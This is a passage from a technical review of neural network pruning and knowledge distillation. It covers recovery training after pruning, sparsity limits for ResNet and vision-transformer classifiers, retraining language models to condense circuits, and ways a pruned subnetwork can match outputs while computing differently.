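The loss for the recovery training often combines distillation with the labels. If *p*<sup>(T)</sup> and *q*<sup>(T)</sup> are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature *T*, and *y* is the correct class, the loss on one image is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big) \;+\; \alpha\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}$$

The factor *T*² compensates for the weaker gradients at high temperatures, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary finetuning on labels, while α = 1 trains the student only to match the teacher's outputs and needs no labels. Values in between still partly reward the student for correcting the teacher's mistakes.

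In pseudocode, with Wanda scores and the same sparsity for every unit, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
f = the trained network, frozen            # the teacher
W = a copy of f's weights                  # the student starts as an exact copy
M = all ones                               # the mask

for s in [0.3, 0.5, 0.7]:                  # a list with one entry means a single cut
    run calibration images through the student; record each layer's inputs X
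    for each layer:
        score = |M * W| * norm(X)          # for magnitude pruning: |M * W|
        M     = 0 for the lowest-scoring share s of each unit's weights, else 1

    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        p    = softmax(f(x) / T)
        q    = softmax(student(x; M * W) / T)
        loss = (1 - alpha) * label_loss(student(x; M * W), y)
               + alpha * T^2 * KL(p, q)
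        W    = optimiser_step(W, loss)     # the teacher and the mask stay fixed

return M * W
```

A weight that one cut removes has a score of zero at the next, so it stays removed.

### Why distillation might help more at high sparsity

At *T* = 1, the gradient of the label loss with respect to logit *i* is *q*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>, where *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the distillation loss is *q*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>. Suppose the original network gives three classes the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the first class is correct. An unpruned copy gives the same probabilities, so its distillation gradient is zero and distillation doesn't change it. Its label gradient is (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10), so training on labels raises the first logit and lowers the other two. Label training therefore moves even an unpruned network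 away from the original, mostly towards greater confidence.

This advantage of distillation exists at any sparsity, but distillation may improve accuracy more at high sparsity. A lightly pruned network soon regains its accuracy with either loss, as the figures for DeiT-III up to 50% sparsity suggest. After heavy pruning, the surviving weights must change a lot, and an ImageNet teacher gives them 1,000 probabilities to match on every image, while a label only identifies one class. Luyckx and Karsmakers argue in *Boosting the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Knowledge Distillation* that many very sparse networks could perform well but fail to converge in ordinary training, and that a teacher's richer targets help them.

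The benefit of distillation can't keep growing as more weights are pruned, though. A network with too few weights can't match its teacher whatever loss it is trained with, so distillation may help most at some intermediate sparsity.

### Tests on smaller image collections

Luyckx and Karsmakers tested their argument with the Knowledge-Distilled Lottery Ticket procedure, which they presented at the ESANN conference in 2026. It adds a teacher to Frankle and Carbin's method for finding winning tickets:

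1. Train a teacher.
2. Draw new random weights θ<sub>0</sub> for a student with the same architecture, and train it by distillation.
3. Remove the 20% of the student's remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, ranking the whole network in one list.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ<sub>0</sub> and retrain them with the combined loss and the same teacher.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

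They ran 25 rounds, which gives a final sparsity of 99.6%. With *T* = 2 and α = 0.25, the labels have a weight of 0.75 and the distillation term has a weight of 1 (0.25 × 2²). They used LeNet-5, a small network, for MNIST, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (64 by 64 pixel images from 200 ImageNet classes). For comparison, they also ran the ordinary lottery ticket procedure, without a teacher.

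The results support the argument only in part, and they are plotted without exact numbers. On the two CIFAR sets, the advantage of distillation grew with sparsity under the Adam optimiser, but was moderate or absent under stochastic gradient descent. On Tiny-ImageNet, distillation with Adam brought modest gains, at low to middle sparsity rather than the highest. On MNIST, distillation helped only at extreme sparsity, and only with stochastic gradient descent.

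Luyckx and Karsmakers use distillation both while forming the mask and while retraining. They don't test either use alone, so the gains could come from better masks or better training. They also measure accuracy rather than agreement with the teacher. The resulting subnetwork, like any winning ticket, contains none of the teacher's weights.

According to He, distillation has limited benefit for sparse networks because they focus on the wrong parts of an image. Heatmaps of a pruned ResNet-20 showed that the network concentrated on the background at the expense of the object. The proposed remedy splits the intermediate activations into a central square, treated as the foreground, and the area around it. For each region, it adds to the usual distillation loss a squared-error term that compares the pruned network's activations with the teacher's. This assumes that the object is in the middle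 of the image.

The paper reports density, the share of weights kept, so a density of 0.9 means 10% sparsity. The table shows top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-20 student with a ResNet-110 teacher. ERK and SNIP are ways of setting the mask before training.

| Training | Unpruned | 10% sparsity, ERK | 10% sparsity, SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 68.76% | 69.50% | 69.26% |
| With ordinary distillation | 70.67% | 71.49% | 70.97% |
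| With separate foreground and background | 71.60% | 71.80% | 71.15% |

Ordinary distillation accounts for most of the gain in the sparse students. Separating the regions raised their accuracy by 0.31 and 0.18 points, compared with 0.93 points for the unpruned student. If the method corrected a problem specific to sparse networks, we would expect the sparse students to gain more than the unpruned one. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the separation changed accuracy by between −0.07 and +2.27 points at 35% sparsity, across three pairs of networks and two kinds of mask.

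One experiment did reach 90% sparsity, where the ResNet-20 student had 63.26% accuracy, but it included no student trained on labels or with ordinary distillation. We therefore can't tell from He's results whether distillation helps more in very sparse networks. The teachers were also larger networks, not unpruned versions of the students, so even a student that matched its teacher perfectly would not have reproduced its own unpruned network.

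### Recovery on ImageNet

Unlike these studies, Zhang's experiments used the full ImageNet, with the unpruned DeiT-III as the teacher. After pruning with Wanda, Zhang trained the remaining weights for two passes through the training images, either on the labels or on the original model's probabilities alone (*T* = 1). The table gives each model's KL divergence from the original, in nats. The next column gives the divergence after dividing all the model's logits by a single number, chosen to bring its confidence as close as possible to the original's.

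| Weight sparsity | Recovery | KL divergence | KL after rescaling | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Labels | 0.75 | 0.20 | 90.0% |
| 70% | Labels | 0.72 | 0.29 | 87.8% |
| 70% | Distillation | 0.15 | 0.15 | 90.7% |
| 90% | Labels | 1.46 | 1.25 | 65.1% |
| 90% | Distillation | 1.03 | 1.03 | 67.0% |

Training on labels moved the unpruned model and the 70%-sparse model about equally far from the original. The large divergence at this sparsity therefore comes from the recovery method, and anyone who measured only the pruned model would wrongly attribute it to the missing weights. Even at a tenth of the usual learning rate, the unpruned model's divergence reached 0.59, though its accuracy of 83.0% was within a point of the original's.

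The 70%-sparse model's divergence from the original was 0.15 after distillation and 0.72 after training on labels. Much of the difference was in confidence, since rescaling alone reduced the label-trained model's divergence to 0.29. That is still nearly twice the distilled model's divergence, so distillation also preserved the relative probabilities of the classes better.

At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 62.6% after distillation and 61.5% after label training, both more than 20 points below the original. In these results, whether distillation helps more at higher sparsity depends on the measure. Between 70% and 90% sparsity, its advantage over label training fell from 0.57 to 0.43 in KL divergence and from 2.9 to 1.9 points in agreement, but its advantage in KL divergence after rescaling rose from 0.14 to 0.22. Zhang's confidence intervals don't cover variation between recovery runs, so a gap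 of one or two points may be partly due to chance. Recovery also lasted only two passes, so a 90%-sparse classifier may be able to do better than these figures.

### New weights, and perhaps a new computation

Retraining changes the surviving weights, so a strong connection in the recovered network may have grown only to replace something that pruning removed. This is a problem for interpretation, and none of these measures detects it.

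Zhang found that the recovered models were more sensitive than the original to disrupted nodes. With a random 10% of its nodes replaced by their average activations, the original kept 76% of its accuracy. The distilled 70%-sparse model kept only 55%, although it agrees with the original on 90.7% of intact images. The unpruned model trained on labels kept 74%, so the fragility comes from pruning, not retraining. This fragility doesn't prove that the sparse model computes its answers differently, since the same computation with less redundancy would also be fragile.

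A study of language models looked at specific mechanisms. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT-2, which has six. The developers of DistilGPT-2 started it from copies of every other GPT-2 layer, then trained it on text and on GPT-2's probabilities. Earlier researchers had already worked out which of GPT-2's attention heads perform two small tasks:

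- **Names.** After "Anna and Paul went to the park. Paul gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna".
- **Years.** After "The siege lasted from the year 1532 to the year 15", it should continue with a number above 32.

| | GPT-2 Small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on names | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Accuracy on years | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability on valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

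DistilGPT-2 did worse than chance on names because it tended to rank the repeated name higher. In GPT-2, heads in layers 9 to 11 copy the right name into the answer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for heads with similar attention patterns in DistilGPT-2, but none of them boosted the right name as GPT-2's heads do. None of DistilGPT-2's layers contributed much to the right answer either.

The mechanism for comparing two years seems to have survived in part. Head 1 of layer 9 contributes to it in GPT-2, and head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT-2 has nearly the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret this as active remapping of the mechanism into a shallower network. A simpler explanation is that DistilGPT-2 inherited the head, since it started from copies of GPT-2's layers and both are head 1 in their layers. If it did inherit layer 9, it also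 received two of the heads that copy names but still lost that function, so starting from the teacher's weights would not guarantee that a mechanism survives.

The study covers only two tasks and one pair of models, and removing half of the layers is more drastic than removing scattered weights. DistilGPT-2 is also not a close copy of GPT-2 overall, since its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is about 50% higher. Still, the results show that distillation can preserve one mechanism and destroy another in the same student, and that an average over ordinary text wouldn't reveal which one was preserved.

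### Retraining in order to shrink a circuit

If retraining can move a computation, it can also be a tool for making the computation easier to find. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains language models so that a chosen behaviour needs fewer edges. A removed edge carries the activation from an altered input, as in Edge Pruning. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The method starts with all edges in place and repeats four steps:

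1. Estimate the importance of every remaining edge from gradients, and remove the lowest-scoring 30%.
2. Train the adapter to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit.
3. Check on held-out data that accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points, and that the adapted model's perplexity on other text has risen by no more than 5%.
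4. If either check fails, restore the previous state and try a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit had fewer edges than the circuit found in the frozen model using the best gradient score, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same rounds without training the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the retraining rather than from a more careful search. Ordinary finetuning on the task roughly halved the circuits but still left them 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones.

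Senthil Kumar also tried pruning schedules that used fewer cuts to reach the same number of edges, with up to four times as many training steps per cut. The table gives median accuracy on the task.

| Route | 16 edges or fewer | 17 to 200 edges | More than 200 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small cuts | 96.5% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| Five cuts | 45.0% | 78.0% | 97.7% |
| One cut | 2.6% | 53.3% | 82.3% |
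| Random edges | 0.1% | 25.0% | 47.9% |

Gradual pruning is therefore worth the extra steps mainly when very little of the network will remain. For circuits with more than 200 edges, five pruning steps worked as well as many. These thresholds are for edges in language models, so they don't carry over to weights in image classifiers, but the same trade-off may well apply.

A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all. Of the 19 circuits with 13 or fewer edges, 11 contained no smaller subset that met the accuracy limit. The matching frozen circuits had at least 68 edges, too many to test every subset.

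A condensed circuit belongs to the adapted model, however, so its value as evidence about the original depends on how much the adapter changed. Still, it gave the original model's answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and in most cases all of its edges also appeared in the larger circuit from the frozen model. In 10 of the 11 cases where Senthil Kumar could compare them, it also predicted the original model's mistakes better than an equally sized circuit from the frozen model did.

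The result for the names task in GPT-2 is less reassuring. Earlier researchers had assigned roles to 26 heads. The frozen circuit, with 61 heads, contained 25 of these, while the condensed circuit, with 24 heads, contained 17. The heads missing from the condensed circuit include three of the eight backup heads, which mainly take over when the heads that normally copy the name fail.

Senthil Kumar then altered the signal that, according to the published account, steers the model away from the repeated name. The answer flipped as that account predicts in 93.0% of cases in the condensed, retrained circuit, 73.5% in a frozen circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified model. So the account fits the retrained circuit better than it fits the unmodified model, which it was meant to explain.

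## How sparse image classifiers can be made

Published methods can remove half of ResNet-50's weights without lowering its ImageNet accuracy, or 90% of them with a loss of two or three percentage points. The vision transformer DeiT-III lost more than 20 points with 90% of its weights removed, even after brief retraining.

A ResNet-50 that sorts images into 1,000 classes has about 25.6 million weights. Pruning leaves 12.8 million of them at 50% sparsity, 5.1 million at 80%, 2.6 million at 90%, 1.3 million at 95%, about 510,000 at 98% and 256,000 at 99%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore halves the number of remaining weights, as does going from 98% to 99%. At 95%, the whole network has fewer weights than the last layer had before pruning, which was about 2 million (2,048 × 1,000).

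### Results on ImageNet

Without retraining, pruning starts to reduce accuracy early. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) removed the smallest weights across the network, 1% at a time, until accuracy had dropped by more than about one percentage point. ResNet-50 could lose 33% of its weights and AlexNet 46%.

Even brief retraining extends this range considerably. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) compares its method, Hybrid Mag–SER, which finetunes briefly between cuts, with several others. At 50% sparsity, both Hybrid Mag–SER and UniPTS, which takes 16,000 training steps, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 0.4 points. AC/DC, which trains for much longer, raised it by 0.2 points. A stricter pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights so that some graphics processors can skip them, raised it by 0.1 points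 after repeated training.

For higher sparsities, *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) compares its own method, CS, with iterative magnitude pruning, GMP (2017), DNW (2019) and STR (2020). At about 95% sparsity, ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 68.3% to 72.4% across the methods, with CS the highest. Some of the difference may come from training, since the methods used different learning-rate schedules and numbers of passes through the data.

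Vision transformers have attention heads and MLP neurons that one can remove whole. Simoncini, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic ViTs from Pretrained Models without Retraining*, present a method, SnapViT, that does this in three steps:

1. Score every head and neuron by its average squared gradient on 1,000 ImageNet images. The loss compares the network's outputs for different crops of the same image, so it needs no labels.
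2. Search for a set of factors that rescale these scores, with one factor per head and one per MLP. Each candidate set prunes the model to several sparsities, and the search favours sets that keep the pruned models' embeddings (their internal summaries of an image) close to the original's.
3. Rank all heads and neurons by their rescaled scores, and cut the list at whatever sparsity is wanted.

The second step is an output-preservation objective applied to the embeddings instead of the class probabilities. To measure accuracy, Simoncini and colleagues train a new linear last layer on the pruned model's embeddings, so "without retraining" refers only to the rest of the network.

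*STARFISH* (2026) tested recovery after heavier structured pruning. Removing 80% of the targeted units from two DeiT transformers reduced their accuracy to 1–2%, and recovery raised it to 57% and 64%.

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. It lists top-1 accuracy before and after pruning, and the last column gives agreement with the unpruned network where available.

| Network | Method | Removed | Accuracy | Retraining | Agreement |
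|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Smallest weights | 33% of weights | 73.0% after | None | |
| ResNet-50 | AC/DC | 50% of weights | 76.8% → 77.1% | Long | |
| ResNet-50 | UniPTS | 50% of weights | 76.1% → 75.8% | Short | |
| ResNet-50 | UniPTS | 70% of weights | 76.1% → 74.7% | Short | |
| ResNet-50 | Pruning and retraining | 90% of weights | 73.9% after | Yes | |
| ResNet-50 | CS | 95.3% of weights | 72.4% after | Yes | |
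| ConvNeXtV2-B | Hybrid Mag–SER | 50% of weights | 86.7% → 85.3% | Short | |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Hybrid Mag–SER | 70% of weights | 86.7% → 81.4% | Short | |
| ViT-B/16 | Hybrid Mag–SER | 50% of weights | 85.1% → 83.4% | Short | |
| DeiT-III B/16 | Wanda | 50% of weights | 83.7% → 81.6% | Two passes, labels | 90.4% |
| DeiT-III B/16 | Wanda | 70% of weights | 83.7% → 80.4% | Two passes, labels | 87.8% |
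| DeiT-III B/16 | Wanda | 80% of weights | 83.7% → 76.9% | Two passes, labels | |
| DeiT-III B/16 | Wanda | 90% of weights | 83.7% → 62.6% | Two passes, distillation | 67.0% |
| DeiT-III H/14 | SnapViT | 50% of weights, as heads and neurons | 86.5% → 80.4% | Last layer only | |
| DeiT-III H/14 | SnapViT with weight correction | 50% of weights, as heads and neurons | 86.5% → 82.8% | Last layer only | |
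| DeiT B/16 | SnapViT | 50% of weights, as heads and neurons | 81.8% → 82.6% | 300 passes, distillation | |
| DeiT | STARFISH | 80% of MLP units | 79.7% → 57.4% | Fast recovery | |
| DeiT | STARFISH | 80% of MLP, query and key units | 81.7% → 64.0% | Fast recovery | |
| VGG-16, one image | Distillation Guided Routing | 86.5% of channels | 70.8% → 70.8% | None | 100%, by design |
| DeiT-III B/16, one class | Learned mask | 85.0% of nodes | | None | κ = 0.69 |

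The weight correction in the DeiT-III H/14 row refits the remaining weights layer by layer, as SparseGPT does. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points without gradient training of the network itself.

The pruned DeiT B/16 scored 0.8 points higher than the original, but this is weak evidence that pruning helped. The pruned network also received 300 more passes through ImageNet with a different network as its teacher, and no unpruned copy was given the same extra training for comparison. With a new linear layer, its accuracy averaged 75.9% across seven image collections, compared with 78.5% for the original, so it lost some of what the original had learned beyond ImageNet. That loss may not matter to someone who wants a small ImageNet classifier, but it does matter if the subnetwork is meant to behave like the original.

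### Why the sparsities can't be ranked

Three figures in this field are not directly comparable, because they count different units and the methods do different jobs. Distillation Guided Routing removes about 87% of channels, pruning can remove 90% of a classifier's weights, and Edge Pruning removed 99.96% of a language model's edges.

If every layer of VGG-16 keeps 13.5% of its channels, only 0.135², or 1.8%, of the weights between layers remain, because a weight is kept only when the channels at both ends are. The one-image subnetwork is therefore much sparser in weights than the classifier at 90%, but it works for only one photograph rather than for every image.

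The conversion goes the other way for edges, because a circuit can lose nearly all of its edges and still keep most of its weights. The circuit also only has to preserve the network's answers to one kind of question.

Theory also suggests that removing neurons and removing weights are different problems. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) studies how wide a random network must be before pruning can make it approximate a single target neuron well. If the input has enough dimensions, removing whole neurons requires a width that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, while a width that grows with log(1/ε) is enough for removing single weights. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% then takes 100 times the width when removing neurons and about twice the width when removing weights. The result is about random networks, so it doesn't predict any row of the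 table, but it gives a reason to expect that removing 80% of neurons is harder than removing 80% of weights.

Sparsity results can be usefully compared when they share the same unit, images and required output. The ResNet-50 rows mostly meet this condition, so the next question is easier to answer for weights than for any other unit.

### Where accuracy breaks down

As sparsity increases, accuracy usually falls slowly at first and then quickly. When Zhang pruned DeiT-III with Wanda and retrained it on labels, it lost 1.2 points of accuracy between 50% and 70% sparsity, 3.5 between 70% and 80%, and 15.4 between 80% and 90%. ResNet-50 shows no comparable drop up to 95% sparsity.

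The transformer scores lower even though it keeps more weights. DeiT-III B/16 has 86.6 million parameters, so it keeps about 8.7 million at 90% sparsity, more than three times as many as ResNet-50, yet it scores 62.6% and ResNet-50 scores 73.9%. Two passes through the training images may be too few for a network that has lost nine-tenths of its weights. The architectures also differ, so this comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

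#### Training length

The results at 50% sparsity suggest that training length matters. Short retraining left ResNet-50 slightly below its original accuracy, while a full training run brought it slightly above. At 70% sparsity, UniPTS lost 1.4 points of accuracy and Hybrid Mag–SER lost 2.0.

Some methods use much more training than others. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) repeated the whole training schedule each time they pruned 20% of the remaining weights, which takes 14 further runs to pass 95% sparsity. These differences make it hard to tell whether a newer method finds better masks or just benefits from more computation.

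#### Model size and pretraining

Larger models can lose a larger share of their parameters when the task stays the same. Simoncini and colleagues found this by pruning the whole DeiT-III family, from 22 million to 632 million parameters. At 50% sparsity, the largest model lost an average of 3.4 points across the seven image collections, but after weight correction it was 0.9 points better than the original. Weight correction did not help the smallest model at high sparsity, perhaps because it had only about 11 million parameters left at 50%, too few for better weights to make a difference.

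Large transformers don't always tolerate heavy pruning. Two others, SigLIPv2 ViT-G/16 with 1.2 billion parameters and DINOv3 ViT-H+/16 with 840 million, held up until 30% sparsity and then deteriorated sharply. Simoncini and colleagues suggest that they tolerated less pruning than DeiT-III because they were pretrained on more data. DeiT-III trained on 13 million images, DINOv3 on 1.7 billion and SigLIPv2 on 10 billion, and more data may spread knowledge more evenly over the weights, leaving fewer parts that are clearly unnecessary. This is plausible, but the models also had different training objectives. DeiT-III learned from labels and had already been finetuned on ImageNet, which resembles several of the test collections.

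ConvNeXtV2-B also shows that a model's size is not a reliable guide to how well it tolerates pruning. It is larger and more accurate than ResNet-50, but with the same brief retraining it lost 5.3 points of accuracy at 70% sparsity, while ResNet-50 lost 2.0.

#### Layer allocation

A network can fail because one layer becomes too narrow, even when the average sparsity is modest. To prevent this, SnapViT removes at most 80% of the heads and 95% of the MLP neurons in any block, which leaves at least two heads and 154 neurons per block in a ViT-B/16.

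Within these limits, how the pruning is distributed across the network still affects accuracy. Simoncini and colleagues pruned DINO ViT-B/16 to 50% with and without the learned factors, then classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Average accuracy was 56.6% without the factors, 60.1% with factors for the MLPs, and 63.5% with factors for the heads as well. The learned allocation pruned most from the MLPs in the last five of the 12 blocks and very little from the early blocks.

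The images used for scoring also affected accuracy. For the same model at 40% sparsity, scores from ImageNet photographs gave up to 6.4 points more accuracy than scores from abstract computer-generated patterns.

#### What the test measures

The sparsity at which performance breaks down also depends on the test. Cassano and colleagues used the features of pruned ImageNet classifiers to locate objects in photographs. ViT-B/32 located objects about as well as before pruning at several sparsities up to 90%, but got much worse beyond 95%. The two ResNets stayed fairly steady at all the sparsities tested, even though their classification accuracy fell at high sparsity.

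At high sparsity, the smaller networks lost less accuracy than the larger ones on distorted images, such as silhouettes and pictures with false colours. This seems to contradict the DeiT-III results, but the tests and pruning methods were different. A larger network may also start with more accuracy to lose.

### Why small image collections allow more sparsity

Many of the highest published sparsities come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *ZO-SAM* (2026) gives results on both for ResNet-50 trained with MEST, a sparse training method, combined with ZO-SAM. These results can be compared with ImageNet results for the same architecture.

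| Image collection | Unpruned | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 75.2% |

At 95% sparsity, ResNet-50 loses 1.2 points of accuracy with 10 classes and 2.4 with 100. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best result in the earlier table is about four points below the usual unpruned accuracy. The methods differ, but the loss grows with the number of classes, as we would expect if fewer weights can be removed when the task is harder.

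ImageNet classifiers are harder to prune than CIFAR-10 classifiers partly because they have more classes to separate. The last layer needs 20,480 weights on CIFAR-10, 1% of what it needs on ImageNet. If pruning removes 95% of the weights in every layer, each ImageNet class keeps about 102 of its 2,048 connections to the rest of the network, and at 99% it keeps about 20. The earlier layers also have to supply features that separate about 120 dog breeds, whereas CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs.

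*SAFE* (2025) lists results for the same network, VGG-19, on two datasets with different numbers of classes. As pruning with MLPrune raised the network's sparsity from 90% to 99.5%, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.6% to 51.0% on CIFAR-100. The two datasets contain similar photographs, so most of the difference must come from CIFAR-100's finer classes and smaller number of training images per class.

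The size of the original network matters just as much. At 98% sparsity on CIFAR-100, VGG-19 reached 66.8% accuracy with MLPrune, while the much smaller ResNet-32 reached only 37.9%. A network that can lose 98% of its weights may simply have been far too large for its task.

The sparsity at which a network's accuracy collapses can depend heavily on the method used, even when everything else stays the same. On CIFAR-10 at 99.5% sparsity, one of the older methods reduced VGG-19 to 10.0% accuracy, which is chance, while SAFE kept it at 93.6%. Testing only the older method would have greatly underestimated how sparse this network can be while staying accurate.

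### Does pruning find the sparsest network?

We can measure how far pruning falls short only if we know the sparsest network that solves the task. In *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, Zhang and Papyan (2024) designed a problem small enough that they could search for this network. Each of their networks takes the two coordinates of a point and predicts which arm of an angular spiral the point lies on. A network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each has 609 parameters (560 weights and 49 biases).

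Zhang and Papyan first train a network for every combination of layer widths from 1 to 16, and keep the combination that reaches the target accuracy with the fewest parameters. They then try masks that remove individual weights from a network with those widths. They skip masks that leave a neuron without an input or an output, and masks that differ from another only in the order of the neurons. This left 25,992 masks for a target of 95% accuracy. For 99.5% it left 266 million, of which they could try only 63,208.

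They compared the search with nine pruning methods. The table gives the smallest number of non-zero parameters that reached each target.

| Method | 95% accuracy | 99.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 30 | 45 |
| Best pruning method | 44 | 61 |
| RigL, which moves connections during training | 52 | 84 |
| Best method that prunes before training | 51 | 78 |

Among the pruning methods, the lottery ticket procedure produced the sparsest network at 95% accuracy, and GMP, which removes small weights gradually during training, produced the sparsest at 99.5%. The gap at 95% accuracy was between 95.1% and 92.8% sparsity, so the less sparse network kept nearly 50% more weights.

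Some of the surplus weights did nothing, because pruning often left weights that led into a neuron with no surviving outputs, or out of one with no surviving inputs. The same problem disconnected many of the single-filter circuits in AlexNet when Hamblin and colleagues ranked all kernels in one list. The problem became worse in wider networks. Nearly every method failed at a width of 256 neurons, even though a wider network contains more possible subnetworks, so its best one can't be worse than a narrower network's.

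The search trained tens of thousands of networks from different random weights and kept the best, so lucky starting weights may have given it an unfair advantage. Zhang and Papyan tested this by starting the pruning methods from the same weights as the search's best network, and the methods still did worse than the search. Setting the layer widths to the right values helped somewhat more, but only two of 18,954 runs matched or beat the search.

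The search isn't optimal either. A second search, starting from the best weights the first had found, needed only 26 parameters for 95% accuracy and 38 for 99.5%, so the true gap may be larger than the first comparison suggests.

Zhang and Papyan expect these problems to be worse in large networks, since a method that fails on an easy task is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That is reasonable, but nobody can check it by running the search on ResNet-50. The problems could be milder there, because disconnected weights might be a small share of the 1.3 million that remain at 95% sparsity, or because retraining might make better use of a poor mask when there are more weights to adjust. The sparsities in the ImageNet table are certainly possible, but the table doesn't show how much higher they could go. The experiment also used labels as its target, so it doesn't measure how small a subnetwork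 could be while reproducing a particular network's outputs.

### Theoretical limits

Another approach is to calculate the sparsity limit from the trained network. In *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask when the weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the original's include a sparse network. Near the trained weights, these settings form an ellipsoid. It is long in flat directions, where the weights can move far without raising the loss much, and short in steep ones.

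A network with *k* surviving weights lies in a *k*-dimensional subspace. A theorem from convex geometry says that a randomly oriented subspace almost certainly meets such a region if *k* is above a threshold, and almost certainly misses it if *k* is below. This gives a sharp estimate of the smallest share of weights that can remain:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}, \qquad r_i^2 = \frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_i}$$

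*D* is the number of weights, λ<sub>i</sub> is the curvature of the loss in direction *i*, and *R*² is the sum of the squares of the removed weights. Each flat direction adds nearly 1 to the sum over directions and each steep one adds nearly 0, so the network has to keep roughly as many weights as there are steep directions.

For example, suppose ε = 0.01, *R*² = 0.01, and 98% of directions have a curvature of 0.02 while the other 2% have a curvature of 200. Each flat direction then contributes 0.99 and each steep one 0.01, so the network has to keep ρ = 3.0% of its weights, a maximum sparsity of 97.0%. If the removed weights are twice as large, *R*² is 0.04 and the network has to keep 5.8%. According to the formula, then, it is best to remove the smallest weights, and training that ends in a flat region or shrinks many weights should make a network easier to prune.

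Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks with an L1 penalty on the weights, then removing the smallest weights all at once. The table shows their results converted to sparsity.

| Network and images | Predicted limit | Measured limit |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 96.1% | 95.7% |
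| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 97.4% | 97.1% |

The agreement, which they describe as nearly perfect, looks weaker when measured by the number of weights that remain. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 needed about a third more weights than predicted. One small fully connected network also ended up slightly sparser than its predicted limit, at 98.3% instead of 97.9%, so the formula is better treated as an estimate than as a strict bound.

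The estimate also applies only near one set of trained weights, and extensive retraining can move the surviving weights out of the region where the ellipsoid describes the loss. The L1 penalty had already pushed most weights close to zero, so the predicted and achievable limits may differ for a network trained without it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test full ImageNet, so their work gives no limit for the ResNet-50 rows in the table.

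Other theorems address whether substantial pruning is possible in principle. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) claims the first rigorous proof that pruning a network after training can remove a fixed share of its weights. This result doesn't follow from the existence of good subnetworks inside large random networks. The proof covers wide networks, which is consistent with evidence that networks with the most spare capacity are the easiest to prune.

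## Checking that the subnetwork works as the full model does

A subnetwork can give exactly the full network's output and still compute it differently. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, and the first has activation *h*<sub>1</sub> = 1 on a given image. The second unit takes *h*<sub>1</sub> as input and has activation *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>) = 0. The output is *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> = 1. If we remove the first unit by setting *h*<sub>1</sub> to zero, *h*<sub>2</sub> rises to ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and the output stays at 1. A mask that keeps only the second unit therefore has 50% sparsity and perfect fidelity on this image, even though in the full network that unit's activation was zero and the whole output came from the unit that the mask removes.

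Testing on more images may not reveal the problem. For example, if *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0 on another image, the full network outputs 0 + 1 = 1, and so does the subnetwork.

A subnetwork can also match the full network's output because the contributions it leaves out happen to cancel. Suppose five units contribute 4, −3, 1, 2 and −2 to a logit, for a total of 2. The fourth unit alone also gives 2, because the other four contributions sum to zero. The first and fifth units together give 2 as well, as do the first three. A penalty on size favours the fourth unit alone, although this leaves out the largest positive and negative contributions. If the first unit contributed 1 instead of 4 on another image and the others stayed the same, the full network's logit would be −1, while the subnetwork's would still be 2.

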